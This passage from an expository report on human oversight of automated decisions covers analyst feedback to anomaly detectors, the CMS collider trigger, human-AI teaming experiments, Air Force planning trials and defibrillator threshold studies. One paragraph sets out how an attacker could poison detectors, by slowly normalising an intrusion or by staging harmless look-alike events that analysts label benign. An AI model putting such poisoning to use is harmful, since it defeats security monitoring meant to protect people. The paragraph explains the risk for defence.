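But correct answers from the analyst sometimes made the detector worse. Feedback lowered its F1 from 0.74 to 0.14 when it had to find Japanese characters among handwritten digits. When it had to find boots or sandals among other clothes, feedback made no difference and F1 stayed below 0.05. Those anomalies were close to the average case, so the detector struggled to find even one to show the analyst. A version of Active Anomaly Discovery scored 0.56 and 0.54 on the same two tests. An engineer would need to try several methods on recorded cases before trusting any of them to learn from people.

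### More anomalies of the same kind

Feedback can also narrow a search while appearing to improve it. Gronewald and colleagues simulated an auditor who reviewed four batches of 25 entries, with the detector retraining after each batch. On the synthetic ledger, the simulated auditor found an average of 68.3 anomalies in these 100 entries, compared with 40.0 in the first 100 entries of the original list. When the detector retrained without the auditor's labels, the average was 40.3, so the gain came from the labels.

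Of the eight kinds of anomaly in the ledger, the original list found an average of 2.7, the labelled reviews 3.0 and the retraining without labels 3.3. In each of the three labelled runs, a single kind made up 79–91% of the anomalies found. The auditor can label only what the detector shows, so if the first answers confirm a few secret bank accounts, the detector brings up more of them and the auditor never gets to say that weekend postings matter too. Three runs on one synthetic ledger are not much evidence, but Active Anomaly Discovery might well have the same weakness, since it also presents only the top case for labelling.

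Even when there is no feedback, counting the anomalies a detector finds can hide the fact that it misses some kinds. On the largest of four real ledgers, to which the researchers had added anomalies, three detectors each placed an average of 98 anomalies in their first 100 entries. At least 95.8 of the 98 were postings to an account that the company had never used before. On the synthetic ledger, two detectors that found few anomalies near the top reached all eight kinds within 1,386 entries. The detector that found the most in its first 1,000 entries did not reach one of the kinds until entry 4,641. Gronewald and colleagues recommend that systems deliberately look for kinds of anomaly that no reviewed entry represents. A simple way to do that would be to reserve some reviews for entries further down the list.

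### Analysts who are always right

Das, Dinkins and Gronewald and their colleagues all used known answers in place of an analyst. This makes experiments easy to run and repeat, but real analysts make mistakes and may disagree about what is interesting. *SNAD* (2026), which describes an astronomy project, notes that the definition of an anomaly depends on the expert and the task. The project has therefore split into several sub-projects.

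*Anomaly detection in Fink* (Pruzhinskaya, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used by real astronomers. Each night an unsupervised detector ranks the changes a survey telescope has recorded in the sky, and the system sends experts the ten most unusual by Slack and Telegram. In its first year, from January 2023, it picked out 30 previously unreported supernovae and nine new dwarf novae, which are double stars that flare up repeatedly. Experts can label the candidates, and the team uses Active Anomaly Discovery to retrain the detector on those labels. The discoveries came from the system as a whole, so they do not show how much the labels helped.

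Lists of top-ranked candidates from real data can also contain fewer interesting cases than the benchmarks suggest. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues describe an earlier project in which 12 experts inspected 150 top-ranked candidates and considered seven scientifically interesting.

### A detector with no time for labels

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN brings bunches of protons together 40 million times a second. Its CMS experiment cannot store all the results, so a *trigger* keeps about 100,000 collisions a second for closer examination and discards the rest. The hardware has 3.8 microseconds for each decision, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). Discarded collisions cannot be recovered, and no physicist could label a collision before the trigger has to decide.

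Most of the trigger consists of rules for collisions that physicists already want to see. An unsupervised detector called AXOL1TL looks for unusual collisions that those rules don't cover. It is a form of autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and rebuild them. It trained on a random sample of collisions, so common kinds get low scores and unusual ones get high scores. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that AXOL1TL and a companion detector, CICADA, take 50 to 80 nanoseconds to produce a score.

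Physicists cannot use the formula for the best threshold here because they do not know how common undiscovered particles are and have not agreed how bad it would be to miss one. Instead, they decide how many collisions they can keep per second and, as Pearkes (2025) explains, choose the threshold that produces that rate. One way is to score a random sample of collisions and find the score that the right share of them exceed. To keep 1,500 of 40 million collisions a second, they would set the threshold at the score that about one in 27,000 collisions exceeds.

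The table shows how many collisions AXOL1TL selected in 2024 at three settings. The CMS Collaboration's settings range from "very tight", at 450 collisions a second, to "very loose", at 3,800, with "medium" at 1,500.

| Setting | Collisions recorded | Missed by every other trigger rule | Share missed by the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tight | 948 million | 48 million | 5% |
| Tight | 2,617 million | 318 million | 12% |
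| Medium | 4,216 million | 738 million | 17% |

Loosening the setting from very tight to medium kept about four times as many collisions overall, but 15 times as many of those the trigger would otherwise have lost. This is probably because AXOL1TL tends to select busy, energetic collisions, and the ordinary rules already catch the most extreme of these. According to Vami, the collisions that only the anomaly detectors selected made up less than 1% of the trigger's total rate.

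A high score may still mean only that a collision was crowded. Pearkes (2023) shows the highest-scoring collision that the ordinary rules had missed in a sample from 2023. It had 12 jets and 75 separate collision points, which was busy compared with the 2018 data used to train the detector.

Without labels, physicists can check the detector by looking for particles they already know. Two of these, the J/ψ and the Z boson, stand out clearly in the data AXOL1TL selected, and the detector favoured the rarer Z boson more strongly. Physicists have yet to search these data for new particles. In an earlier set of stored collisions, five anomaly-detection methods found no significant sign of new particles. In simulations, all five were more sensitive than a general search but less sensitive than a search designed for the particular signal.

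CMS updated AXOL1TL in 2025 and allowed it to keep more collisions per second, according to Giorgetti (2025). Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that for most simulated signals, the new version catches a larger share than the old one when both keep the same number of collisions per second. ATLAS, another experiment at the collider, is cautiously introducing its first anomaly-detection trigger. The trigger's hardware stage keeps one collision per second, with an eventual target of 500.

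### Choosing a rate instead of a threshold

A fixed threshold does not produce a fixed rate. Over the hours of a run the beams thin out and fewer protons collide at once, so scores fall and fewer collisions pass. Emami, Tosciri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC*, tested a controller that adjusts the threshold after each batch of collisions. If e is the observed rate minus the target, then

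change in threshold = K_p × e + K_d × (change in e since the last batch)

where the engineers choose the constants K_p and K_d beforehand. In simulation, the controller recorded up to about 70% more of the signal than a fixed threshold did, while keeping to the same rate limit.

With such a controller, people choose the target and leave the threshold to the machine. For a trigger with several rules, they also have to write down what matters to them. In one version, the controller's task is to minimise

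|rate − target| / 4,000 + (1 − share of known signals caught) / 0.05

so missing the target by 4,000 collisions a second counts as much as losing 5 percentage points of the known signals. This is a human judgment about the costs of error, made before the run, and anyone can read it and object to it.

Holding the rate steady suits a collider, where any new particles are too rare to affect it. The same rule would be dangerous in missile defence. During a raid, more objects would get high scores, and the controller would raise the threshold to bring the rate back down. But the best threshold, according to the formula, would be lower than before, because an attack would be more likely.

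### Labels and rates compared

Labelling takes more human effort than choosing a rate. The experiments used 50 to 100 answers for each dataset, and people would have to give more whenever the data changed. Choosing a rate is a single decision, although the CMS Collaboration also has to monitor its anomaly detectors and retrain them as the beams and equipment change.

A detector is better suited to finding new kinds of event when people control only how often it flags events, because no earlier labels have biased it towards familiar ones. But the designers' choice of measurements still influences what it finds. AXOL1TL, for example, tends to select busy collisions. Running a labelled and an unlabelled detector side by side, as AI2 did, seems a sensible compromise where people have time to review cases.

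A wrong label can affect many cases. If the backup server in the example had been leaking data, the analyst's mistaken answer would also have lowered the score of any other computer leaking data in the same way. Active Anomaly Discovery limits the damage by keeping the weights close to equal. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) proposes letting factory quality engineers edit the detector's stored record of what is normal, without retraining the detector. A mistaken edit might be easier to find and undo than a mistake spread across a network's weights. The paper also cites a method by Vishwakarma and others in which people's answers change only the threshold, with a guarantee on the false-alarm rate.

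Missing labels can also do harm. The connected-vehicle system in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) treats every flagged anomaly as a false alarm in later training unless an expert confirms it. If experts were too busy to respond, the system could learn to ignore real faults.

Attackers could exploit either method. A detector without labels learns what is normal from the data, so an attacker can try to make strange behaviour common. The system that Smith-Renner and colleagues built for military bases updates its model of normal activity whenever new sensor data arrive. An intruder who came slightly closer to the fence each week might eventually count as normal. Where analysts supply labels, an attacker could stage harmless events that resemble a planned attack. The analysts would correctly label these events harmless,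 which would lower the real attack's score. Das, Dinkins, Gronewald and their colleagues did not test such deliberate poisoning, and the collider provides no evidence about it because nobody there is trying to deceive the trigger.

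## Experiments on AI advice to people who must decide quickly

The value of decision support depends on whether people can tell good advice from bad. Experiments suggest that they can do this only partly. With a machine's advice, people usually decide better than they would without it, but often worse than the machine would alone.

### People, machines and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did alone and together. The analysis expresses the 370 resulting comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

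People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination falls at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores.

The result reversed when people were better at the task than the AI, and the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both results with the same experimental design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone recognised fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and reached 69% with advice, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. People alone classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and reached 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging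 when to trust the AI.

The effect of combining people with AI also depended on the type of task. It was negative (g = −0.27) when people chose between fixed options, as they almost always do in fast decision loops. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the effect was positive (g = 0.19), though too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Better models have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments).

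The newer studies also weaken the most hopeful finding of 2024. AI helped people by a wide margin when it was better than they were, but not when they were better. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, which only three of the earlier experiments had tested. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, which had made no clear difference in 2024. These comparisons are exploratory, because experiments that divide up the work may differ from the others in many other ways.

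AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses are also slightly unfair to the combination of person and AI, because they compare it with whichever of the two did better alone, chosen after seeing the results. When the two are about equally good, chance helps decide which scores higher, so the score the combination has to beat tends to be inflated. This could explain a small deficit, but not one as large as −0.54.

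Combining people and AI can succeed when nobody has to judge the AI's advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Pooled diagnoses from people and AI systems were more accurate than those from people or AI systems alone, because the two tended to make different errors. Meyer and Kuchar's calculation requires such a difference in errors. Pooling would suit a fast decision only if people could give their opinions in time.

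### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI tools with officers who plan air operations under pressure, in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) says that machine support in the first experiment, in April 2025, could "dramatically reduce decision time", but gives no figures. The figures in the table come from the next two experiments.

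| Experiment | Task | People alone | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | About 16 minutes, 3 options | About 8 seconds, 10 options |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a sequence of actions | About 19 minutes, 48% of options viable | Under a minute, 97% viable with the best tool |

The figures for DASH 2 come from an interview with a general who took part, published in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He also said that not all the machines' options were viable. For example, a tool might propose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for a cloudy sky. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools were about as accurate as people and generated 30 times as many options, though that figure may count the output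 of a whole session.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that American, Canadian and British operators in DASH 3 used tools from six companies and one military team. They worked on problems that included moving aircraft to new bases and finding a bomber a route, refuelling and other support. One lieutenant described some of the machines' plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point.

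The comparison in DASH 3 disadvantaged the people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them unfamiliar problems to solve in an hour (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). Everyone received about 20 pages of background beforehand, and people forgot some of it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all this material for its software. This kind of planning is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

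The published figures compare people with machines. They do not show how good the final choices were when people picked from the machines' options, or how often people noticed a bad one. This is the main question for decision support, and it is pressing because the tools produce so many options. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A person checking all of one tool's solutions within that hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, a rate at which about 90 of every 300 would be invalid. The accounts also give no results from simulated battles, so it is unknown whether the faster plans would have worked better against an enemy.

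Later experiments have not filled these gaps. In May 2026 the Air Force linked AI tools for three successive steps: identifying what can be done about a target, choosing the means and planning the support. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and a week later, with the tool, completed five or six. Some of that gain could have come from a week's practice. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), published after the latest event, mentions data on the operators' workload but no measure of how well they performed.

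### Telling people less

If people give advice the wrong weight, a designer can change what they see. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, replaced an AI's score with a statement of whether the score was above or below a cutoff. This discards information, so it could not help anyone who used the score perfectly, but it can help people who trust their own impressions too much.

Suppose an AI gives a loan applicant a 60% chance of repaying on time, while a loan officer who reads the application would say 30%. If the AI has taken everything in the application into account, the officer should approve the loan, but an officer who gives too much weight to their own reading will refuse it. If the screen shows only that the AI's estimate is above 50%, the officer can't tell this applicant from one the AI put at 90%, and is more likely to approve the loan. But an officer with strong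 doubts may then also refuse an applicant the AI put at 95%, because the screen no longer shows how confident the AI was.

Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best cutoff is usually close to the score at which someone who knew nothing else would change their decision. This requires that small changes in the cutoff have little effect on who follows the advice, and that the cases in which people follow it be fairly typical. The cutoff is 50% if both kinds of error are equally bad, and about 1% if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier worked example.

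They tested this with 149 American loan specialists, who had an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 real applications for a bonus of 10 cents per correct decision. The specialists made ten decisions under each of five conditions, in random order: without AI, with the full score, and with a yes-or-no signal at 30%, 50% or 70%.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
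|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| Full score | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

The signal at 50% beat the full score by 4 percentage points, or about 3 after adjusting for differences between the applications. Signals at the other two cutoffs were no better than no advice, so the benefit depended on the choice of cutoff, not on simplicity alone. Specialists who could choose their own cutoff tended to pick one above 50%, much as the users in Wiczorek and Zirk's experiment preferred high thresholds.

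The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time. Even with the best form of advice, the specialists were less accurate than that, because they knew nothing about the applicants that the AI did not. Coarser advice makes sense where the law or the risk of a lawsuit requires a person to decide. Otherwise, this experiment better supports leaving the decision to the AI.

### Advising less often

A system can also withhold advice that is unlikely to help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen asked 1,096 people online to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. Each person judged 50 defendants, giving an estimate before seeing any advice. A program then compared that estimate with an algorithm's and chose whether to show the algorithm's figure. The program had learned from 6,250 earlier estimates which kinds of cases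 the algorithm was likely to judge more accurately than a person.

Other participants received advice always, never or at random. A final group received it exactly when the algorithm was closer to the truth, which requires already knowing the outcomes. Noti and Chen scored each answer as 1 minus the square of its error, so a perfect answer scores 1. The average scores were 0.719 without advice, 0.755 with random advice, 0.770 with constant advice, 0.781 with the learned policy and 0.825 with perfectly timed advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. On a simpler score, 1 minus the error, people with the learned policy did slightly better than the algorithm, 0.622 to 0.603.

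The learned policy gave advice in 37% of cases. When it did, people whose figure differed from the algorithm's adopted the algorithm's figure 74% of the time, compared with 31% when advice was constant. This may be partly because people take advice more seriously when it is rare. In the group with randomly timed advice, those who happened to receive less of it followed it more.

Selective advice also changed which errors people made. Noti and Chen counted an estimate above 30% as a prediction that the defendant would break the terms. Compared with constant advice, the learned policy cut false alarms from 38% to 23% but raised misses from 42% to 51%. Converting these rates as before gives a d′ of about 0.5 with constant advice and 0.7 with the learned policy. People with the learned policy were better at telling the two groups of defendants apart, but they were also more reluctant to predict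 a violation. In missile defence, where misses are much worse than false alarms, that reluctance could outweigh the improvement.

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) takes a related approach, in which the system learns which advice a particular person is likely to accept and offers only that advice. Advising people every time would be the best policy if they always recognised good advice and considering it took no time or effort.

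### Staff who noticed wrong scores

Professionals can sometimes recognise bad advice in real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, United States, where staff decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016 a program gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. It flagged those with the highest risk that a child would have to leave home, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged call uninvestigated. A technical fault made the program use wrong values for some inputs, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong, though most were close to the correct ones.

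Staff investigated 66% of all flagged calls, but only 57% of those that the program would not have flagged if its inputs had been correct. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. What happened next suggests that they were right to do so, since more than half of the underrated families they investigated in this range went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

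These staff had advantages that an officer facing a missile would lack. They had heard the call and had time to look up the family's records. Many had also learned the job before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff who start with the program might rely on it more.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) is much more pessimistic about human oversight. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and compared what they ask for with research on what people can do. Most of the research suggests that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. For example, police in London thought a face-recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were, and American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant.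 Green mentions the child-welfare study, but contrasts it with evidence that an algorithm's errors make experts' judgments worse.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The hotline staff caught some errors because they had information of their own, whereas the loan specialists had none and mostly did harm by disagreeing. Even the hotline staff investigated only nine percentage points less often than overall when a flag was wrong. The hotline result is good evidence for letting staff overrule the program, but a poor reason to use a program known to be faulty.

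Green's greater worry is that the promise of oversight makes officials comfortable with bad algorithms and shifts the blame to junior staff when something goes wrong. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they adopt it, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. Agencies would do all this before the algorithm is in use, so it would be possible even for a system that acts in milliseconds.

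### Adding a person to patch a machine

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe the "MABA-MABA trap", the mistake of assuming that adding a person to an automated system simply combines the strengths of both. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker who worries that an algorithm is inflexible, for example, may require a person in the loop because people are flexible. But the new arrangement has problems of its own, such as handovers, boredom and misplaced trust, and the person may lose the flexibility that the lawmaker wanted.

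Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers first decide what role the person should play. The roles they list include correcting errors, keeping a system going when something fails, justifying decisions, protecting people's dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. These roles need different designs and can conflict. For example, a person whose job is to slow things down cannot also help a ship fire in time, and one assigned to take responsibility may be unable to correct errors. Lawmakers should then regulate the person and the machine as one system, as they already do to some extent with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Crootof and colleagues take no general position on whether people or algorithms should decide.

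### Minutes and seconds

Of the experiments in this section, only the Air Force's clearly put people under severe time pressure, and its operators had minutes rather than seconds. The loan specialists had no deadline and spent about 43 seconds on each application with the best signal, only three seconds less than with the full score. The hotline staff could consult records. Noti and Chen's method requires people to form an opinion before they see any advice, and a fast loop may not leave time for that. Neither meta-analysis reports separate results for people working against a deadline. Earlier studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite suggest that time pressure makes people rely on machines too much, so these results probably overstate how well human judgment would do in faster tasks.

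No experiment here identifies how short a deadline turns advice into automation. The threshold depends on the task, and a practical test would be whether people still treat good and bad recommendations differently. Designers could mix known errors into a rehearsal, shorten the deadline step by step and record how often people accept good and bad recommendations. Once people accept both equally often, the machine is in effect making the decision, and any rejections add errors at random.

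An imperfect human check can also be worse than none. Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 actions, of which 970 are right. A person with enough time vetoes half of the 30 bad actions and 5% of the good ones. This prevents 15 bad actions and blocks about 49 good ones, so the check is worthwhile if a bad action does more than about three times as much harm as blocking a good one. If a rushed person stops only a tenth of the bad actions and still vetoes 5% of the good ones, the check is worthwhile only if a bad action does more than about 16 times as much harm.

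## Clinical trials of medical devices that act on settings chosen beforehand

When a heart goes into a lethal rhythm, the patient may faint within seconds, too soon for a doctor to approve a shock. An implanted defibrillator therefore acts alone, using settings a doctor chose at an earlier appointment. Cardiologists have compared such settings in large randomised trials, and the results contradicted what doctors had long believed about where to set the threshold.

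### How a defibrillator decides

A defibrillator monitors the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, for two dangerous rhythms. In *ventricular fibrillation*, the muscle quivers and the circulation fails. In *ventricular tachycardia*, the ventricles beat too fast but may still pump enough blood to keep the patient conscious.

*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* (Fleeman and Aleong, 2019) describes how the device decides whether to treat a fast heart rhythm. First, the heart rate must exceed a programmed cutoff for a programmed time. The device may then check whether the rhythm began in the ventricles, using clues such as how suddenly it started and how regular it is. Ventricular tachycardia usually starts abruptly and is regular, whereas exercise speeds up the heart gradually and atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the upper chambers,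 makes the beat irregular. Some devices also compare recent beats with a stored normal one and withhold treatment if at least three of the last eight match it. If the device treats the rhythm, it can first try *pacing*, a burst of small electrical pulses that often stops tachycardia painlessly, and give a shock if pacing fails.

Doctors call treatment for any other rhythm *inappropriate*. Atrial fibrillation is the most common cause of these false alarms. In two large trials of the early 2000s, the rate of inappropriate shocks reached 13–17%.

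### MADIT-RIT: three settings compared

The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups. All had new defibrillators to prevent a first cardiac arrest. The table shows how long a fast heart rhythm had to last in each group before the device treated it, as given in the American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014).

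| Beats per minute | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

A heart rate of 180 beats a minute could set off treatment after 2.5 seconds in the conventional group and after 60 seconds in the delayed group, but not at all in the high-rate group.

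The next table compares the two newer settings with the conventional one. A hazard ratio of 0.45 for death means patients died at 45% of the rate in the conventional group. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| First inappropriate treatment | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
| Death from any cause | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |
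| First faint | 1.32 (0.71–2.47) | 1.09 (0.58–2.05) |

Both newer settings cut inappropriate treatment by more than three quarters. The high-rate setting also reduced deaths. The delayed setting probably did too, though its result fell just short of statistical significance. According to the American College of Cardiology, no earlier trial had lowered mortality through programming alone.

The result on deaths is less precise than the one on inappropriate treatment. *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* reports only 71 deaths over an average of 1.4 years. If the groups were equal in size, the hazard ratios imply about 35 deaths with conventional settings, 16 with high-rate settings and 20 with delayed ones. The high-rate setting could plausibly reduce the risk of death by anywhere from 15% to 76%.

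The main concern was fainting, since a patient may collapse if the device waits too long. Neither newer setting increased fainting significantly, but the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a doubling. The trial also cannot show which change helped most, because each newer setting combined more than one. The high-rate setting raised the cutoff and lengthened the delay above 200 beats a minute, and the delayed setting added rhythm checks between 200 and 249 beats a minute along with its longer delay.

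### ADVANCE III: a few more seconds

A second trial changed only the waiting time. In *Effect of long-detection interval vs standard-detection interval for implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*, Gasparini, Proclemer and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 1,902 patients at 94 centres to one of two settings. With the standard setting, the device detected a dangerous rhythm when 18 of the last 24 intervals between beats were too short. With the longer one, it needed 30 of the last 40. At 200 beats a minute, 18 intervals take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9 seconds, a difference of 3.6 seconds.

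Even this short wait reduced treatments from 67 to 42 per 100 patient-years, and first inappropriate shocks from 11.6 to 5.1. There were 6.3 deaths per 100 patient-years with the standard setting and 5.5 with the longer one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014) suggests that MADIT-RIT may have found a clearer effect on deaths because its delays were different.

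Fainting rose from 1.9 to 3.1 per 100 patient-years, but this increase was also not statistically significant. If it is real, the longer wait spares about five patients a first inappropriate shock for each additional faint. Many patients might accept that, though fainting is much worse while driving than while sitting in an armchair. The trial was too small to show whether the increase is real. To have an 80% chance of confirming a 60% increase, researchers would need to observe about 140 faints. At the average rate in ADVANCE III, that would take roughly 5,700 patient-years, and the trial had about 1,650.

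### Why treating less can help

*The Defibrillation Conundrum* (Clementy, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) reports that most episodes of ventricular tachycardia end within 30 seconds, whereas fibrillation rarely stops by itself. It cites a study in which requiring 30 of 40 fast heartbeat intervals before treatment, instead of 12 of 16, prevented 91% of treatments while adding about five seconds at 200 beats a minute. In MADIT-RIT, the count for appropriate pacing was 111 in the conventional group, 38 in the high-rate group and 20 in the delayed group, while appropriate shocks did not differ significantly. Much of the pacing that doctors classed as appropriate was therefore probably unnecessary.

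Doctors had been trying to detect fast ventricular rhythms when they needed to detect dangerous rhythms that would not stop without treatment. These are much rarer, and in signal detection theory a rarer event calls for a higher threshold. Waiting also improves the evidence, because a rhythm that has lasted nine seconds is more likely to need treatment than one that has lasted five.

Doctors may also have underestimated the harm of a false alarm. Clementy and colleagues argue that shocks themselves injure the heart, and cite a study in which weak hearts pumped less well after a test shock but recovered within four hours. Fleeman and Aleong are less certain. They describe a study of 1,411 patients in which repeated shocks caused by atrial fibrillation were associated with a higher risk of death, but shocks caused by a faulty wire were not. If the electricity were to blame, both should have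 been harmful, so the shocks may partly be a sign of a sicker heart. MADIT-RIT does not show which explanation is right, because inappropriate pacing fell much more than inappropriate shocks did, and the American College of Cardiology suggests that unnecessary pacing may be harmful too.

### Doctors' judgment and trial evidence

Before these trials, doctors thought that a defibrillator needed a low cutoff and quick detection to prevent sudden death, and they accepted that these settings would cause more inappropriate shocks. Clementy and colleagues say that doctors tended to over-treat to protect their patients and, above all, to reassure themselves.

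A doctor could hardly have discovered the mistake from experience. Based on the MADIT-RIT figures, a doctor with 50 patients on each setting would expect three or four deaths in the conventional group and one or two in the high-rate group over 17 months, a difference too small to tell from chance. Unnecessary treatment is also harder to notice than a missed arrhythmia, because a patient treated for a tachycardia that would have stopped anyway looks like a success, while a death from an untreated arrhythmia is an obvious failure of the settings.

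Human judgment played a part in finding the better threshold. Researchers suspected that the usual settings were too aggressive, chose the alternatives and decided which outcomes to count. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* reports that in PREPARE, an earlier study without randomisation, 9% of patients with less aggressive settings had a shock in the first year, compared with 17% of patients without them. The trials show that a setting tested on hundreds of patients can be better than one based on what seems safest. They did not test whether doctors could do better still by adjusting the setting to each patient.

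### Reprogramming older devices

Changing a threshold is quick, but the new settings spread slowly to patients who already had defibrillators. Martini, Kalscheur and colleagues (2022), in *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, cite a registry of patients who received their devices before MADIT-RIT. Within 20 months of the trial's publication, doctors had reprogrammed 64% of these devices, but had given only 2% the high-rate or delayed settings. Martini and colleagues suggest that doctors may leave a device alone until it gives an inappropriate treatment, so patients may have to suffer one before they benefit from the trial.

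In one study, the researchers' own clinic applied a standard protocol to all 193 eligible patients, whether their devices were old or new. None had an inappropriate treatment, compared with six of 254 earlier patients at the same clinic. Fainting was also less common, and the death rate was about the same. The comparison was not randomised, nearly all the patients were male veterans, and six cases are very few. The study is better evidence that a clinic can apply a protocol consistently than that reprogramming saves lives. Doctors still had to decide which patients should not get the standard settings, such as those with an inherited rhythm disorder or a previous appropriate treatment.

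The Heart Rhythm Society published an expert consensus statement on programming in 2015, updated its advice for particular manufacturers in 2019 and reaffirmed the statement in 2020. In *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals*, Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues (2024) report that current guidelines recommend higher cutoffs, longer detection and strict checks on the type of rhythm, and warn that such settings could make a device more likely to miss fibrillation. The cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff had already accepted when the trial came out that some important arrhythmias would go undetected. In an editorial quoted by Stuart in *AHA*, he still advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy", because patients would do better overall.

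The doctor's setting works well for most episodes, but one manufacturer has added a safeguard for when it appears to be failing. The electrical signal can weaken as fibrillation continues, and the device may then miss some beats. If a second measurement suggests this is happening, the software lowers the rate cutoff and requires only six short intervals before a shock. *A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance* describes a patient whose device had a high cutoff and a long detection time, which may have contributed to missed beats. The safeguard activated, and the device delivered the first shock 24 seconds after the fibrillation began.

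### Telling an insulin pump about breakfast

Users of diabetes devices have more to do. An automated insulin system combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that adjusts the dose day and night. In the usual *hybrid* version, the user enters the carbohydrates in each meal, and the pump gives a dose before the food raises the user's glucose. A user who plans to exercise can also raise the system's glucose target beforehand so that it delivers less insulin, which is much like changing a threshold in advance.

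*The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of announcing a meal. Twenty adolescents with type 1 diabetes ate two kinds of breakfast at home, each with about 30 grams of carbohydrate. They ate each breakfast three times with an announcement and three times without, and the researchers randomised which condition came first. Half the participants used a Medtronic system and half a Tandem one.

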